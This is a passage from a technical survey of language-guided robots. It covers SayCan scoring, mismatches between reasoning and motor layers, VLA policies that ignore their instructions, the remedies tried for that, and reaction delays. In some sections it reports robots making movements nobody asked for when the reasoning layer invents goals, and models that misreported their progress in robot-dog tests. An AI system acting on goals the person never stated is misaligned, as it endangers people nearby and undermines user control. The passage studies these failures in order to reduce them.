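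If the coffee spills, a builder can check whether the agent layer wrote the wrong goal, a bridge altered the action or the arm moved wrongly. But even a clear contract can fail to pass the person's intent to the arm. In the example, the blue mug appears only in the acceptance criteria. Unless the VLA's instruction also mentions the mug, the verifier can only detect the spill after it happens.

Liu and colleagues measured how much success rates rose when their system could intervene after a failed first attempt. Three policies gained 7.2 to 9.2 percentage points on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, and four gained 0.4 to 1.3 points on LIBERO. These gains came from the verifier, which triggered retries and, on RoboCasa365, could also correct a mistaken judgment that an attempt had failed. The researchers did not test whether more requests changed meaning when the contract was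 removed.

The part of the design that splits a large goal into linked sessions isn't fully implemented, and the supervisor checks the session file only at intervals, which delays each handover. The paper lists 19 supported robots and marks six of them as tested, but it gives no task success rates for real hardware.

### SayCan's scoring rule

A compatibility check can establish that a robot is able to pick up plates. It doesn't estimate whether the robot will manage this plate from where it is standing. SayCan, the first well-known method for matching requests to a robot's abilities, did estimate that. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a wheeled robot at Google 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". A language model scored how likely each description was to be the next step in fulfilling the request. A second network,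 which had learned by trial and error, used the camera image to estimate each skill's chance of succeeding at that moment. SayCan multiplied the two:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = p(\ell_\pi \mid i) \times p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the person's instruction, $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ is the current situation, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of steps so far, and scores the skills again, repeating this until "done" has the highest score.

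The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gave it. This leaves out failures that do harm, such as knocking over a mug.

Suppose the kitchen robot has just put the near plate on the counter. These invented numbers show its next two choices:

| Where the robot is | Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed now | Score |
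|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the counter | Pick up the far plate | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| At the counter | Go to the table | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.270** |
| At the counter | Pick up the blue mug | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| At the table | Pick up the far plate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| At the table | Pick up the blue mug | 0.25 | 0.90 | **0.225** |

At the counter, the rule works well. Picking up the plate is the most useful skill but can't succeed from there, so the robot goes to the table. At the table, the mug's handle hangs over the plate, making the plate hard to grasp, while the mug is easy to grasp. Picking up the mug therefore scores higher, and the robot takes the coffee. The rule can represent "leave my coffee" only as a lower usefulness score, which an easy grasp can outweigh.

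A language model that scored the mug near zero would avoid this, but SayCan had trouble with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". It did better when the model wrote an explanation before scoring.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a valid plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Without the success estimates, the share of valid plans fell to 67%. When the language model instead wrote its steps freely and software matched each one to the most similar skill, 74% of plans were valid. In a real office kitchen, SayCan planned almost as well (81%) but completed only 60% of the tasks. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates.

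Many newer systems have dropped the fixed list, the separate success estimate, or both. Hi Robot's commands are plain sentences, and π0.5 writes the step and produces the movement in the same model, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The reasoning layer may also have to judge what is feasible. In their Google DeepMind study, Hu and colleagues prompt the model for one command that the robot can finish within 10 seconds, and tell it to infer from the steps so far what the VLA can do. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the reasoning layer works this out from the VLA's past attempts. Builders no longer have to train a success estimator for every skill, but they lose a number they could inspect when the robot chooses badly.

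### When a remark becomes a movement

SayCan assumes that the person has asked for something. Commercial robots also chat, so they have to tell a request from a remark. Huang and colleagues tested four such robots (the Unitree G1 and Go2, the AgiBot X2 and the Booster K1) for movements nobody had requested. They ran 133,400 executions across 44 settings.

The taxonomy compares the person's intent ($I_U$), the reasoning layer's interpretation of it ($I_L$) and the motor layer's interpretation ($I_S$). If all three match, the robot does what the person meant.

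| Mismatch | Pattern | Harmless example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation misalignment | $I_U = I_L \neq I_S$ | The robot explains its wave command and waves | 78 |
| Intent misinterpretation | $I_U \neq I_L \approx I_S$ | Someone calls an explanation "of no use" and the robot walks | 70 |
| Hallucinated intent completion | $I_U \neq I_L \approx I_S$ | Someone mentions a street and the robot walks off | 1,240 |

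In a translation misalignment, the reasoning layer interprets the person's request correctly, but the software below it misinterprets the layer's output. Huang and colleagues reverse-engineered the translation software on Unitree robots and found that it can rely on text pattern matching. Such software may treat `wave()` as a command even when a reply includes it only as an example.

The other two mismatches begin in the reasoning layer. In an intent misinterpretation, the layer gets the meaning of the words wrong, as when a Unitree G1 treated a complaint about an explanation as a request to walk. In a hallucinated completion, it interprets the words correctly but adds a goal. For example, the model takes a mention of a street as a wish to go there and works out a plausible direction, and the robot sets off. Similarly, a comment about music can make the robot dance.

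Hallucinated completions made up 89% of the 1,388 cases, and misinterpretations brought the total to 94%. In these cases, the two layers broadly matched each other but not the person's intent, so comparing the command with the reasoning layer's decision would have caught almost none of them.

The percentages are shares of the observed failures, so they don't measure how often a robot makes unrequested movements in ordinary conversation. They also provide little information about how often a clear request gets garbled, because the tests targeted unrequested movements. Nearly half the cases came from setups in which the researchers themselves connected Gemini Robotics-ER 2 to Unitree robots, using reconstructed prompts. Excluding those cases barely changes the split, and hallucinated completions account for 91% of the remainder. Many of the movements were repeatable. On the G1, Huang and colleagues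 could reproduce up to 94% of the robot's available actions without asking for them.

The counts make the categories look more distinct than they are. When someone asked an AgiBot X2 to imagine a soft embrace, it replied that an embrace feels warm and safe, added that it could perform a hug, and then performed one. Huang and colleagues classify this as a goal the reasoning layer invented. But the reply was an offer, so the fault could lie in software that treated the offer as a command. The published reply is shortened, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

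### Is the short list of actions to blame?

According to Huang and colleagues, these mismatches arise mainly because a language model can represent far more meanings than the few dozen actions the motor layer accepts. The two parts were also trained separately for different purposes, so nothing ensures that they agree. As a result, the robot may turn a harmless remark into whichever action is closest. Huang and colleagues also point to the language model's tendency to make up goals.

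Huang and colleagues' counts don't fit well with the explanation that failures come from squeezing the reasoning layer's intentions into a short list of actions. A bad match between the layers most directly explains the 78 translation cases, but even those seem to come more immediately from the text matching. A short list might still lead the reasoning layer to choose something from it, but its length doesn't predict the failures. The AgiBot X2 had 56 actions and one recorded case. The Booster K1 had the same 19 actions under several personalities, and the number of cases ranged from none with "Gentle Ella" to 140 with "Alien Weirdo". The instructions that set up a personality may therefore matter more than the list. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the list by itself or train the layers together, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

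A single model would avoid the text-matching errors, because it has no written reply for other software to search, but it could still move without a request. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence and found that π0.5 still completed the scene's usual task in 64.9% of trials on one group of LIBERO tasks and 78.6% on another, but only 11.7% on a third group, where several tasks share the same scene. The model apparently inferred the goal from the scene when it could. In the kitchen, a VLA trained to clear tables might respond to a comment about the weather by clearing the table.

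A single model can also fail to act on a request it has encoded, even though it doesn't have to reduce the request to a list of actions. When Jiang and colleagues asked a real robot for a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 went for the usual object 80.8% of the time and the requested one 10.8%. Yet from the network's internal signals, they could accurately identify which object the instruction named, so the request had reached the network without controlling the arm.

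Training planning and movement together doesn't solve this either. In *Do What You Say* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues trained a version of π0 to write a plan and then act on it. On familiar tasks its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. Training that directly rewards agreement between reasoning and movement does seem to help. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), it raised the share of gripper states that matched the model's written reasoning from 69.8% to 91.8%, and cut the average position error from 0.40 to 0.17 cm. So Huang and colleagues are probably right that agreement has to be an explicit goal of training.

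### Keeping conversation apart from commands

The simplified robot prompt that Huang and colleagues print sensibly requires the model to return speech and commands in separate fields, and to set the command to "None" if an instruction is ambiguous, unsupported or unsafe. But those conditions don't cover a remark about a street, which isn't an instruction. The prompt should also list "the person didn't ask for anything" as a reason not to move.

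Separate fields help only if the motor layer reads the command field and nothing else, so that no sentence in the spoken reply can start a movement. That should prevent the text-matching failures, although Huang and colleagues tested no remedies. The command side should also handle confirmations. The Unitree Go2 normally asks before it jumps forward, but the researchers got it to jump without asking because the reasoning layer hadn't recognised a request to jump and so never started the confirmation.

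There is better evidence for the "no action" option, though from a different kind of test. Yeke and colleagues' prompt had an added policy on when to hold back. The policy worked well, but only on flawed instructions, so it may not stop a robot from acting on small talk. A robot can also hold back on only part of a request. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, gives credit for finishing the safe parts of a request while declining a risky one. The kitchen robot could likewise carry the plates and issue no command for the newspaper.

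If a request doesn't fit any available command, a builder can expand the set of commands the movement layer accepts. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains a VLA on many styles of command, including small movements described in words. This gives the reasoning layer more ways to specify what the robot should do, but it doesn't stop the robot from making a movement the person never requested.

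Reading the command back gives the person a chance to catch that kind of mistake. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the system gives the user a short sentence with each structured change to a planned movement. In *ReLI* (2025), the user approves or rejects the plan before the robot moves. *SHRIMP* (2026) shows the plan as basic steps. In a user study, this improved people's sense of control and transparency, though that result doesn't show how many wrong movements they caught.

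After reading a command back, the robot must also wait for the person's answer before it moves. In the "of no use" case, the G1 asked whether the person meant moving one metre to the left, but the walking command was sent anyway. Asking about every plate would soon become tiresome, so a builder could reserve the question for movements that don't follow from a clear request. If someone mentions a street, the robot could ask "Do you want me to go there?" and stay where it is until the person says yes.

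## Getting the motor layer to do what it is told

Even a well-worded command may not change what the arm does. Suppose the reasoning layer sends "pick up the white mug" to a VLA. In most of the VLA's training recordings, the target mug was on the left, where the blue mug is now. The arm may pick up the blue mug, even though the reasoning layer chose the right subtask and the grasp was fine.

Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of failure in π0.5, whose attention stayed on the scene's usual object even after the instruction named another. Several research groups trace the problem to the recordings that VLAs learn from.

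### Why ignoring the words costs so little

A robot recording contains hundreds of camera images but usually only one instruction. People also tend to record one task repeatedly in a fixed scene, so a picture of a closed cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". A policy can then work out the task from the picture alone.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, show how little such a policy loses by ignoring the words. Let $a$ be the action, $v$ the camera images and $\ell$ the instruction. The conditional entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who has seen the images. If the images nearly determine the instruction, this is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. The information that the instruction adds about the action, beyond what the images already give, is

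$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v,a) \le H(\ell \mid v) \le \varepsilon.$$

If you can guess the instruction from the picture, having the instruction can't help you predict the movement much better than you could from the picture alone.

Training pushes a policy to predict the recorded actions. The lowest average error it can reach is about $H(a \mid v,\ell)$ if it uses the words and $H(a \mid v)$ if it doesn't. Calling these $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}$,

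$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} + \varepsilon.$$

If 99 of every 100 training images of a table with dishes come with "clear the table" and one comes with "wipe the table", the image leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. Using the instruction can therefore improve the policy's prediction of the robot's action by at most that much. If four instructions were equally common in that scene, the limit would be 2 bits, and a policy that ignored the instruction could do much worse in training than one that used it.

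The inequality shows that a policy can ignore the words and perform almost as well, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a policy. Xu and colleagues argue that training will tend to, because a policy that uses only images is simpler. The bound also applies only to scenes like those in the recordings. In a new kitchen with a different request, a policy that ignores the words could fail completely.

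In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure the problem using "scene entropy", the uncertainty about the task that remains once you know the starting scene. LIBERO, the benchmark behind many of the success rates that VLA developers report, has a scene entropy of 0.880 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks per scene. Guo and colleagues built their own training scenes with a scene entropy of 3.782 bits, equivalent to about fourteen.

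### Testing whether the words matter

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that never received an instruction. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions. It also scored between 86.0% and 99.6% on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. In the fourth group, where ten tasks share one scene, it scored 9.8%, about what picking a task at random would give, while the policy with instructions scored 97.4%.

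These results show that many benchmark tasks can be done without the instruction. They don't prove that a policy given an instruction ignores it, and the 97.4% figure suggests that policies learn to use the instruction when nothing else identifies the task. To find out whether a trained policy follows a command, a tester has to change the command or the scene and see where the arm goes.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained on short movements in a stated direction, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". With the matching camera image, 98% of its movements went the right way. This fell to 63% without an image and to 35% with an image from a recording of the opposite movement, so the image usually outweighed the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports an even worse result for OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA. When asked for a different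 but feasible task in a familiar scene, it targeted the right object in 4.7% of trials and completed the task in 0.4%.

Training a robot on scenes where it needs the instruction to know which task to do doesn't ensure that it will follow instructions. Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on their own scenes, each of which allows between 4 and 16 tasks. They scored choosing the right target separately from completing the movement. On instructions with spatial relations, such as "to the left of", π0.5 chose the right target 99.1% of the time in familiar layouts, and the older π0 98.2%. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions but kept the instruction the same, π0.5 fell to 45.5% and π0 to zero.

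Another group of tasks covered order, conditions and negation, as in "every dish except the blue mug". π0.5 scored 84.1% when the layout and wording were familiar, and between 22.9% and 34.0% when one or both changed. On tasks involving colour, size and shape, the researchers tried doubling the number of recordings per task. This raised the scores but left the gap between familiar and new combinations about as wide.

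Self-driving systems may have the same weakness. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports that some pairs of opposite instructions to driving VLAs produced only small differences in the car's path. Establishing how much of this comes from habits tied to the scene would require controlled training comparisons.

### Familiar tasks and old positions

A policy can respond to the words and still get the task wrong. In typical recordings, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" always goes with roughly the same movement, so the policy can use the sentence as a label for a memorised movement without checking whether that movement suits the scene.

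In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed instructions or object positions in LIBERO and labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials. In 69% of trials, it carried out a familiar behaviour: the scene's original task, another task from training, or a mixture. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%. Only 4% ended in incoherent movement. In one case, the robot was supposed to put a plate on the cabinet but cleanly grasped the bowl and put it there instead, as it had in training.

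In some trials, the change was small enough that the familiar movement was still correct. Excluding those trials, the share of familiar behaviour rises to 87%. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 showed the same pattern.

When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so the robot wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. But when they also swapped two objects, the arm followed whichever object now stood in the original one's place, using vision to correct the details of a movement towards the wrong object.

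In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved an object or asked for a different one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Of the six VLAs tested, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA kept going to the location used in the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. The π-family models mostly went to where the requested object had been during training, even if something else was now there. In the kitchen, this second pattern could lead the arm to the blue mug when the instruction is "pick up the white mug".

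For the most part, π0.5 can find an object that has been moved. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the network's attention for the word "bottle" moved with it, but the arm still tended to go to the old place. The instruction influences the arm by two routes in this model. In the first, the parts of the network that process the image use the object's name to help mark where the object is, and the action part then takes in the result. In the second, the action part takes in the instruction directly.

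With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. It reached the object 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the route through the image blocked. So π0.5 does use information about where the object is, but a learned response to the sentence often overrides it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes lead to the same movement as long as everything is where it was in training, so an ordinary benchmark doesn't expose the conflict.

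A model can also learn to associate a single word with a particular movement. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T-N1.6 had to choose between two objects. It chose correctly every time when the instruction used "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it used "red" or "blue". Guessing would have given 50%. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the arm moved down even when the red object was on top.

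The same experiments included a food-packing task in which every training sequence began with the burger. When asked to pack the fries and then the drink, the policies still tended to start with the burger. Similarly, if a reasoning layer changes the usual order of a job, perhaps because someone is still using a plate, the motor layer could follow the usual order anyway.

### What to do and how to do it

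*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *what-level* instructions, which specify the task, from *how-level* instructions, which specify how to carry it out. For example, "Pick up the far plate" is a what-level instruction, while "Slide it clear of the mug's handle before you lift it" is a how-level one. People's unstated wishes are often about how a task is done, since nobody who asks a robot to clear the table wants it to tip the coffee over.

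The researchers tested five VLAs on simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up and places objects. After each failure, a vision-language model watched the video and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers added this correction to the instruction and ran the trial again from the same start. They also tried a reversed version of the correction, which might say "left" instead of "right", and a retry with no advice.

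| Models | Plain retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs, 390 failures | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better, 294 failures | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Corrections did worse than plain retries with no advice, and they were not clearly better than reversed corrections for any of the five models. The comparison with plain retries is a little unfair to the corrections, because retries used a new random seed while corrections kept the one that had already failed. The comparison with reversed corrections doesn't have that problem. The researchers also checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 matched the actual failure, so bad advice explains only a small part of the result.

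Adding more guidance during the task did further harm. When a second model appended an instruction for the next sub-step at every check, the general VLAs' success rate fell from 69.4% to 56.5%.

Park and colleagues suspected that giving each recording a single instruction teaches a policy which task it is doing but nothing about how to move. To test this, they kept the same recordings and added a sentence to each segment describing its motion. Policies trained with the added text moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of trials, compared with about 53% for policies trained on the original text and 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the text in the training data matters, but the researchers didn't separate the effect of describing the motion from the effect of changing the instruction partway through a recording.

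The improvement was narrow. Task success didn't rise consistently, and the policies did badly on a new benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, where the condition for success appears only in the instruction. In one task, a transparent barrier that the cameras can't see blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies which side is open. In every trial where the arm got the carrot, it went over the barrier. In the other tasks, the robot had to grasp a particular end of the carrot or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel, and the policies complied about as often as they would by chance. The added sentences had mostly described directions of motion and seldom mentioned parts of objects.

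A VLA that follows "move left" may not follow "without touching the blue mug". The motor layer needs training on the kinds of commands it will receive about how to do a task, as in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*.

### Remedies and what each one gained

Researchers have tried changing the data, the order of training, the training objective and how the trained policy produces actions. The table gives one result for each of five remedies. The rows come from different robots and tests, so comparing the gains doesn't show which remedy works best.

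| Remedy | Test | Comparison policy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instruction in scenes that need different movements (Chen and colleagues) | Real arm, objects in new positions | 8% | 88% |
| Early training on words and movements without images (Lin and colleagues) | Real arm, three tasks | 48.3% | 81.7% |
| Early training of the action part on images without words (Xu and colleagues) | Real arm, new objects, containers and surroundings | 40% | 70% |
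| Objective that rewards use of the instruction (Lian and colleagues) | Simulation that looks unlike the training scenes | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Correction while the policy runs (Zhang and colleagues) | Simulation, moved objects | 16.6% | 40.8% |

Counterfactual data addresses the cause most directly. Chen and colleagues pair two recordings that share an instruction but need different movements, so the instruction alone can't determine the action. In simulation, they made the second recording by mirroring the scene and replaying the mirrored path. In their first attempt, they mirrored some scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the camera images looking much the same. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24% because nothing in the images indicated which movement the policy should make.

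On the real arm, each policy trained on 400 recordings. The standard policy, whose recordings all came from one layout, reached objects in new positions in 3 of 40 trials. Spreading the recordings over four layouts raised this to 30, and also training on matching pairs together raised it to 35. Since the number of recordings was the same, the gain came from the choice of recordings and how training used them.

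The benefit doesn't extend far beyond the distinctions in the training data. Chen and colleagues' simulated recordings varied where a bowl should go, but the object was always a bowl. The policy learned to follow instructions that named a new destination, but it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object. *CAST* (2025) keeps the camera image, uses a vision-language model to suggest what else the robot could have done at that moment, and generates a movement to match each new instruction. A kitchen robot would need both this kind of data and recordings that vary the destination.

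Lin and colleagues first trained a policy without images. They cut 9,560 recordings into 33,116 short clips, labelled each with a simple instruction, and trained the policy to predict the movement from the instruction and the robot's joint readings. They then trained it on ordinary recordings with images. The real-arm test included pressing one of four buttons and putting a drink in one of nine places, and the starting scene never revealed the target. The policy succeeded 38.3% of the time without the early training, 48.3% with early training that included the clips' images, and 81.7% with early training that left them out. Each figure comes from 60 trials.

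*APT* seems to do the opposite. Xu and colleagues first train the action part on images without words, so that it learns which movements are plausible in a scene, and add instructions later. They reason that once the action part has learned everything it can from the images, only the words can reduce its error further. But by their own inequality, the words can reduce it by at most $\varepsilon$ on the same kind of data, so the incentive to use them remains weak, and the experiments support the method better than the theory does.

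Lian and colleagues change what training rewards. Alongside the usual error, their objective includes

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v,\ell)}{p(a \mid v)},$$

which is large when an action is much more likely given the instruction than given the images alone. On a real arm that had to pick up the vegetable named in the instruction, the policy succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the version without the new objective. Another method, task scrubbing, makes the visual signs of the task unreliable during training so that the policy has to turn to the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that it reduces shortcuts, but the tests covered only pairs of tasks, and some training runs kept the shortcut.

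The last remedy needs no retraining. π0.5 produces a movement by refining random noise in steps, and $u$ is the change it predicts at each step. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of $u$ comes from the route through the image ($u_g$) and how much from the direct route ($u_d$), then use

$$\tilde{u} = u + \alpha u_g - \beta u_d, \qquad \alpha = 5,\ \beta = 1.$$

This strengthens the first route and removes the second. The correction adds computation to each step, and it lowered success on the original tasks only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. An earlier method that amplified the effect of the whole instruction did slightly worse than plain π0.5 on moved objects, because it strengthened the habit along with the useful signal. The correction works only if the network can locate the object. It didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which π0.5 couldn't reliably pick out by name.

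Some of these remedies have done less well in tests by other groups. Guo and colleagues trained a *LangForce* policy on 16 of their tasks. When they swapped object positions, it chose the right target 6.3% of the time, the same as the comparison policy, and it did worse than that policy on new combinations of familiar words. Xu and colleagues reported that *APT* averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects and changed requests, compared with 11% for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured 18.8% for *APT* and 31.7% for π0.5 on the moved objects, and found the two about equal on changed requests.

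Part of the disagreement may come from the benchmark's software. After correcting how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the policy, Chen and colleagues measured 53.0% for π0.5 on one group of changed requests, where Xu and colleagues report 1%. This is a reason to put more trust in comparisons that hold the data and the test fixed, such as the one with 400 recordings per policy.

### The same weakness in both designs

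In a robot with separate layers, the VLA receives a subtask instead of the person's instruction, and everything above applies to that subtask. A better reasoning layer will choose better subtasks, but it won't make the VLA follow them, because the VLA's own training determined how it responds to words. Rewording "pick up the white mug" won't help if the arm's destination depends on the scene rather than the words.

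Separation does help with requests that contain several tasks. Xu and colleagues asked a real robot running π0.5 to put some items in a storage box and close it, then to put another object on a plate. The model did well when they gave it the two instructions in turn, even with unfamiliar wording, but nearly always failed when they gave it both in one prompt, typically by trying to put everything in the box. A reasoning layer that sends one command at a time avoids this problem. However, all the objects in the test were familiar from training, so it provides little evidence about commands involving new objects.

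The same gap exists within a single model, between its language part and its action part. After training on the robot tasks, the vision-language model inside π0.5 correctly answered three of the twenty questions Guo and colleagues asked it about objects, colours and positions in a scene. Even in episodes where it had the right answer, the robot did the wrong thing about half the time. Putting a more capable model inside the network helped no more than putting one above it would have. Guo and colleagues built a policy around Qwen3-VL-4B, which had answered 19 of the 20 questions before any robot training, and it chose the right target only 6.3% of the time when positions were swapped.

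VLAs can follow short commands, and the VLA in Hi Robot did so when a human expert chose them. Hi Robot split its training recordings into short skills, so the same table appeared in the data with many different commands. That may be why the commands still affected what the robot did.

Anyone choosing a VLA as a motor layer can check for these habits in an afternoon. The tester puts both mugs on the table and asks for the white one, then the blue one, without moving anything. The tester then swaps the mugs and asks again. If the arm goes to the same spot whatever the command, it is responding to the scene and not the words. If it goes to where the named mug used to be, it is following a memorised position. A run with a blank instruction gives a baseline for how much the robot does from habit.

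If the VLA fails, the builder can record more data in which each object appears in varied positions and is sometimes the target and sometimes not. For objects that matter, it may be quicker to specify the target without words. HomeBody passes a point in the camera image instead, so a learned association with the word "mug" can't misdirect the arm. The reasoning layer then has to put the point on the right mug.

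## Supervising the movement and confirming the result

An arm that reaches for the right mug can still drop it, and someone may walk into the kitchen while the arm is moving. The robot therefore has to keep checking the scene against the goal and decide whether to continue, correct the movement or stop. When the movement ends, it has to decide whether the task is done.

The comparison has to cover the whole goal. If the far plate is rising but its rim is tipping the blue mug, the robot should stop, even though the current command is going well. In Anthropic's tests with a real robot dog, Berman and colleagues saw older models get this comparison wrong. The models steered the robot past the table it was meant to find and kept reporting that it was getting nearer as it moved away.

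Even a correct comparison takes time, and the robot usually keeps moving in the meantime.

### How far the robot moves before a correction arrives

If a robot moves at speed $v$ and a correction takes effect after a delay $t$, the robot covers

$$d = v \times t$$

before it changes course, plus the distance it needs to brake.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls, and only one team could use Claude. That team told its dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog headed straight for the people sitting there until the event's organizer grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody was hurt.

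The mistake was in a person's arithmetic, and no slow model was involved. But a five-second command with no checks has the same effect as a five-second delay, because nothing can change the movement until the time is up. The table compares the command with some measured delays.

| What delays the correction | Delay | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A VLA running near the robot, from camera to motion | 0.13 s | 13 cm | 2.5 cm |
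| A five-second command with no checks | 5 s | 5 m | 1 m |
| A language model that gets an image or two and doesn't reason first | 5–15 s | 5–15 m | 1–3 m |
| A language model at a high reasoning setting | 15–60 s | 15–60 m | 3–12 m |

The first row adds up delays measured in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) on a two-armed robot running π0.5. Images reached the computer about 50 milliseconds after the camera captured them, the model took 62 milliseconds, and the arm took 15 to follow a command. The total leaves out network delays and the wait for the next camera frame. Wu and colleagues cut the model's time to 22 milliseconds by having it refine each movement in two steps instead of ten, but this shortens the total delay by less than a third because the camera and motor delays remain.

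A builder can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If the gripper passes 5 cm from the blue mug, a delay of 0.13 seconds limits its speed to 0.4 metres per second, or less once braking distance is included. With a delay of 10 seconds, the limit is 5 millimetres per second. The motor layer therefore has to handle reactions, and an emergency stop shouldn't depend on the reasoning layer.

Short commands limit how far the robot moves when the reasoning layer is slow to respond. In one HODAgent trial on a real humanoid, Chen and colleagues asked the robot to find a person in black and wave. It approached in steps of half a metre or less. When the person said "Stop approaching me!", the part that handles speech needed time to process the words, while the rest of the system kept following the old plan. The robot began another 0.3-metre step 1.46 seconds after the request, and then stopped.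 A single command to walk the whole way could have brought it much closer. A more cautious design would pause as soon as someone speaks and then work out the meaning, though it would sometimes pause needlessly.

A model that plans and programs well may still be poor at correcting a robot's movements. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated much of the robot dog experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. It took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude. But when it tried to retrieve the ball, it could only get the dog behind the ball and knock it roughly towards home. People with hand controllers had succeeded by watching where the ball went after each nudge and adjusting the next one. The dog could also do this under program control, since an Anthropic researcher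 with more robotics experience than the original teams managed to program it.

### Planning the next movement during the current one

A VLA usually outputs a short sequence of actions at a time. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out the sequence, then stands still while the model computes the next one. It doesn't use new images while it moves.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, work out the longest it can take such a robot to react. Let $L$ be the time the model needs and $D$ the time the robot spends on each run of actions. In the worst case, something changes just after the camera has taken a picture. The robot finishes computing from the old picture ($L$), carries out the resulting movement ($D$), and computes again from a new picture ($L$). If the model instead computes continuously while the robot moves, the robot never has to finish a whole run first:

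$$t_{\text{wait}} = D + 2L, \qquad t_{\text{overlap}} = 2L.$$

When each run lasts half a second and the model takes 23.2 milliseconds on a fast processor, the longest reaction time falls from 546.4 to 46.4 milliseconds.

That factor equals $1 + D/2L$, so it depends heavily on how long the robot would otherwise have moved without looking. Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast* reports that an earlier version of the paper gave a speedup of more than 30 times, from tests with longer action sequences and slower hardware. The formula also omits camera and motor delays. Adding the 66 milliseconds that Wu and colleagues measured for these would make the reduction about 5.5 times, though the figure for a real robot would depend on its parts.

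Overlapping creates a new problem. By the time the next movement is ready, the arm is no longer where it was when the model started computing, so the movement begins from the wrong position and the arm jerks. VLASH corrects for this by adding up the actions the robot will carry out in the meantime. If the arm is at $s_1$ and still has actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ to finish, the model plans from

$$s_3 = s_1 + a_1 + a_2.$$

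Tang and colleagues found that VLAs tend to underuse the robot's position, so giving the model a corrected position wasn't enough. They trained it further on examples that pair the same image with several later positions and the movement that fits each. The image alone doesn't determine the right movement in these examples, so the model has to learn to use the position too. Counterfactual recordings teach a VLA to use its instruction in the same way.

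Two fast games show the difference this makes. All four methods used π0.5 on the same laptop.

| Method | Ping-pong balls returned | Whack-a-mole hits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each new movement | 0 of 20 | 3.2 |
| Overlap without correction | 0 of 20 | 8.6 |
| Overlap, fitting new actions to those already under way | 0 of 20 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 of 20 | 28.8 |

Plain overlap shortens reaction time as much as VLASH does but still missed every ball, so VLASH's benefit comes from keeping the movement accurate. On slower tasks such as sorting cubes, VLASH also let the robot move 1.5 to 2 times as fast without losing accuracy. Longer delays still reduced success in simulated LIBERO tasks, from 96.8% without a delay to 94.6% with a delay of three control steps.

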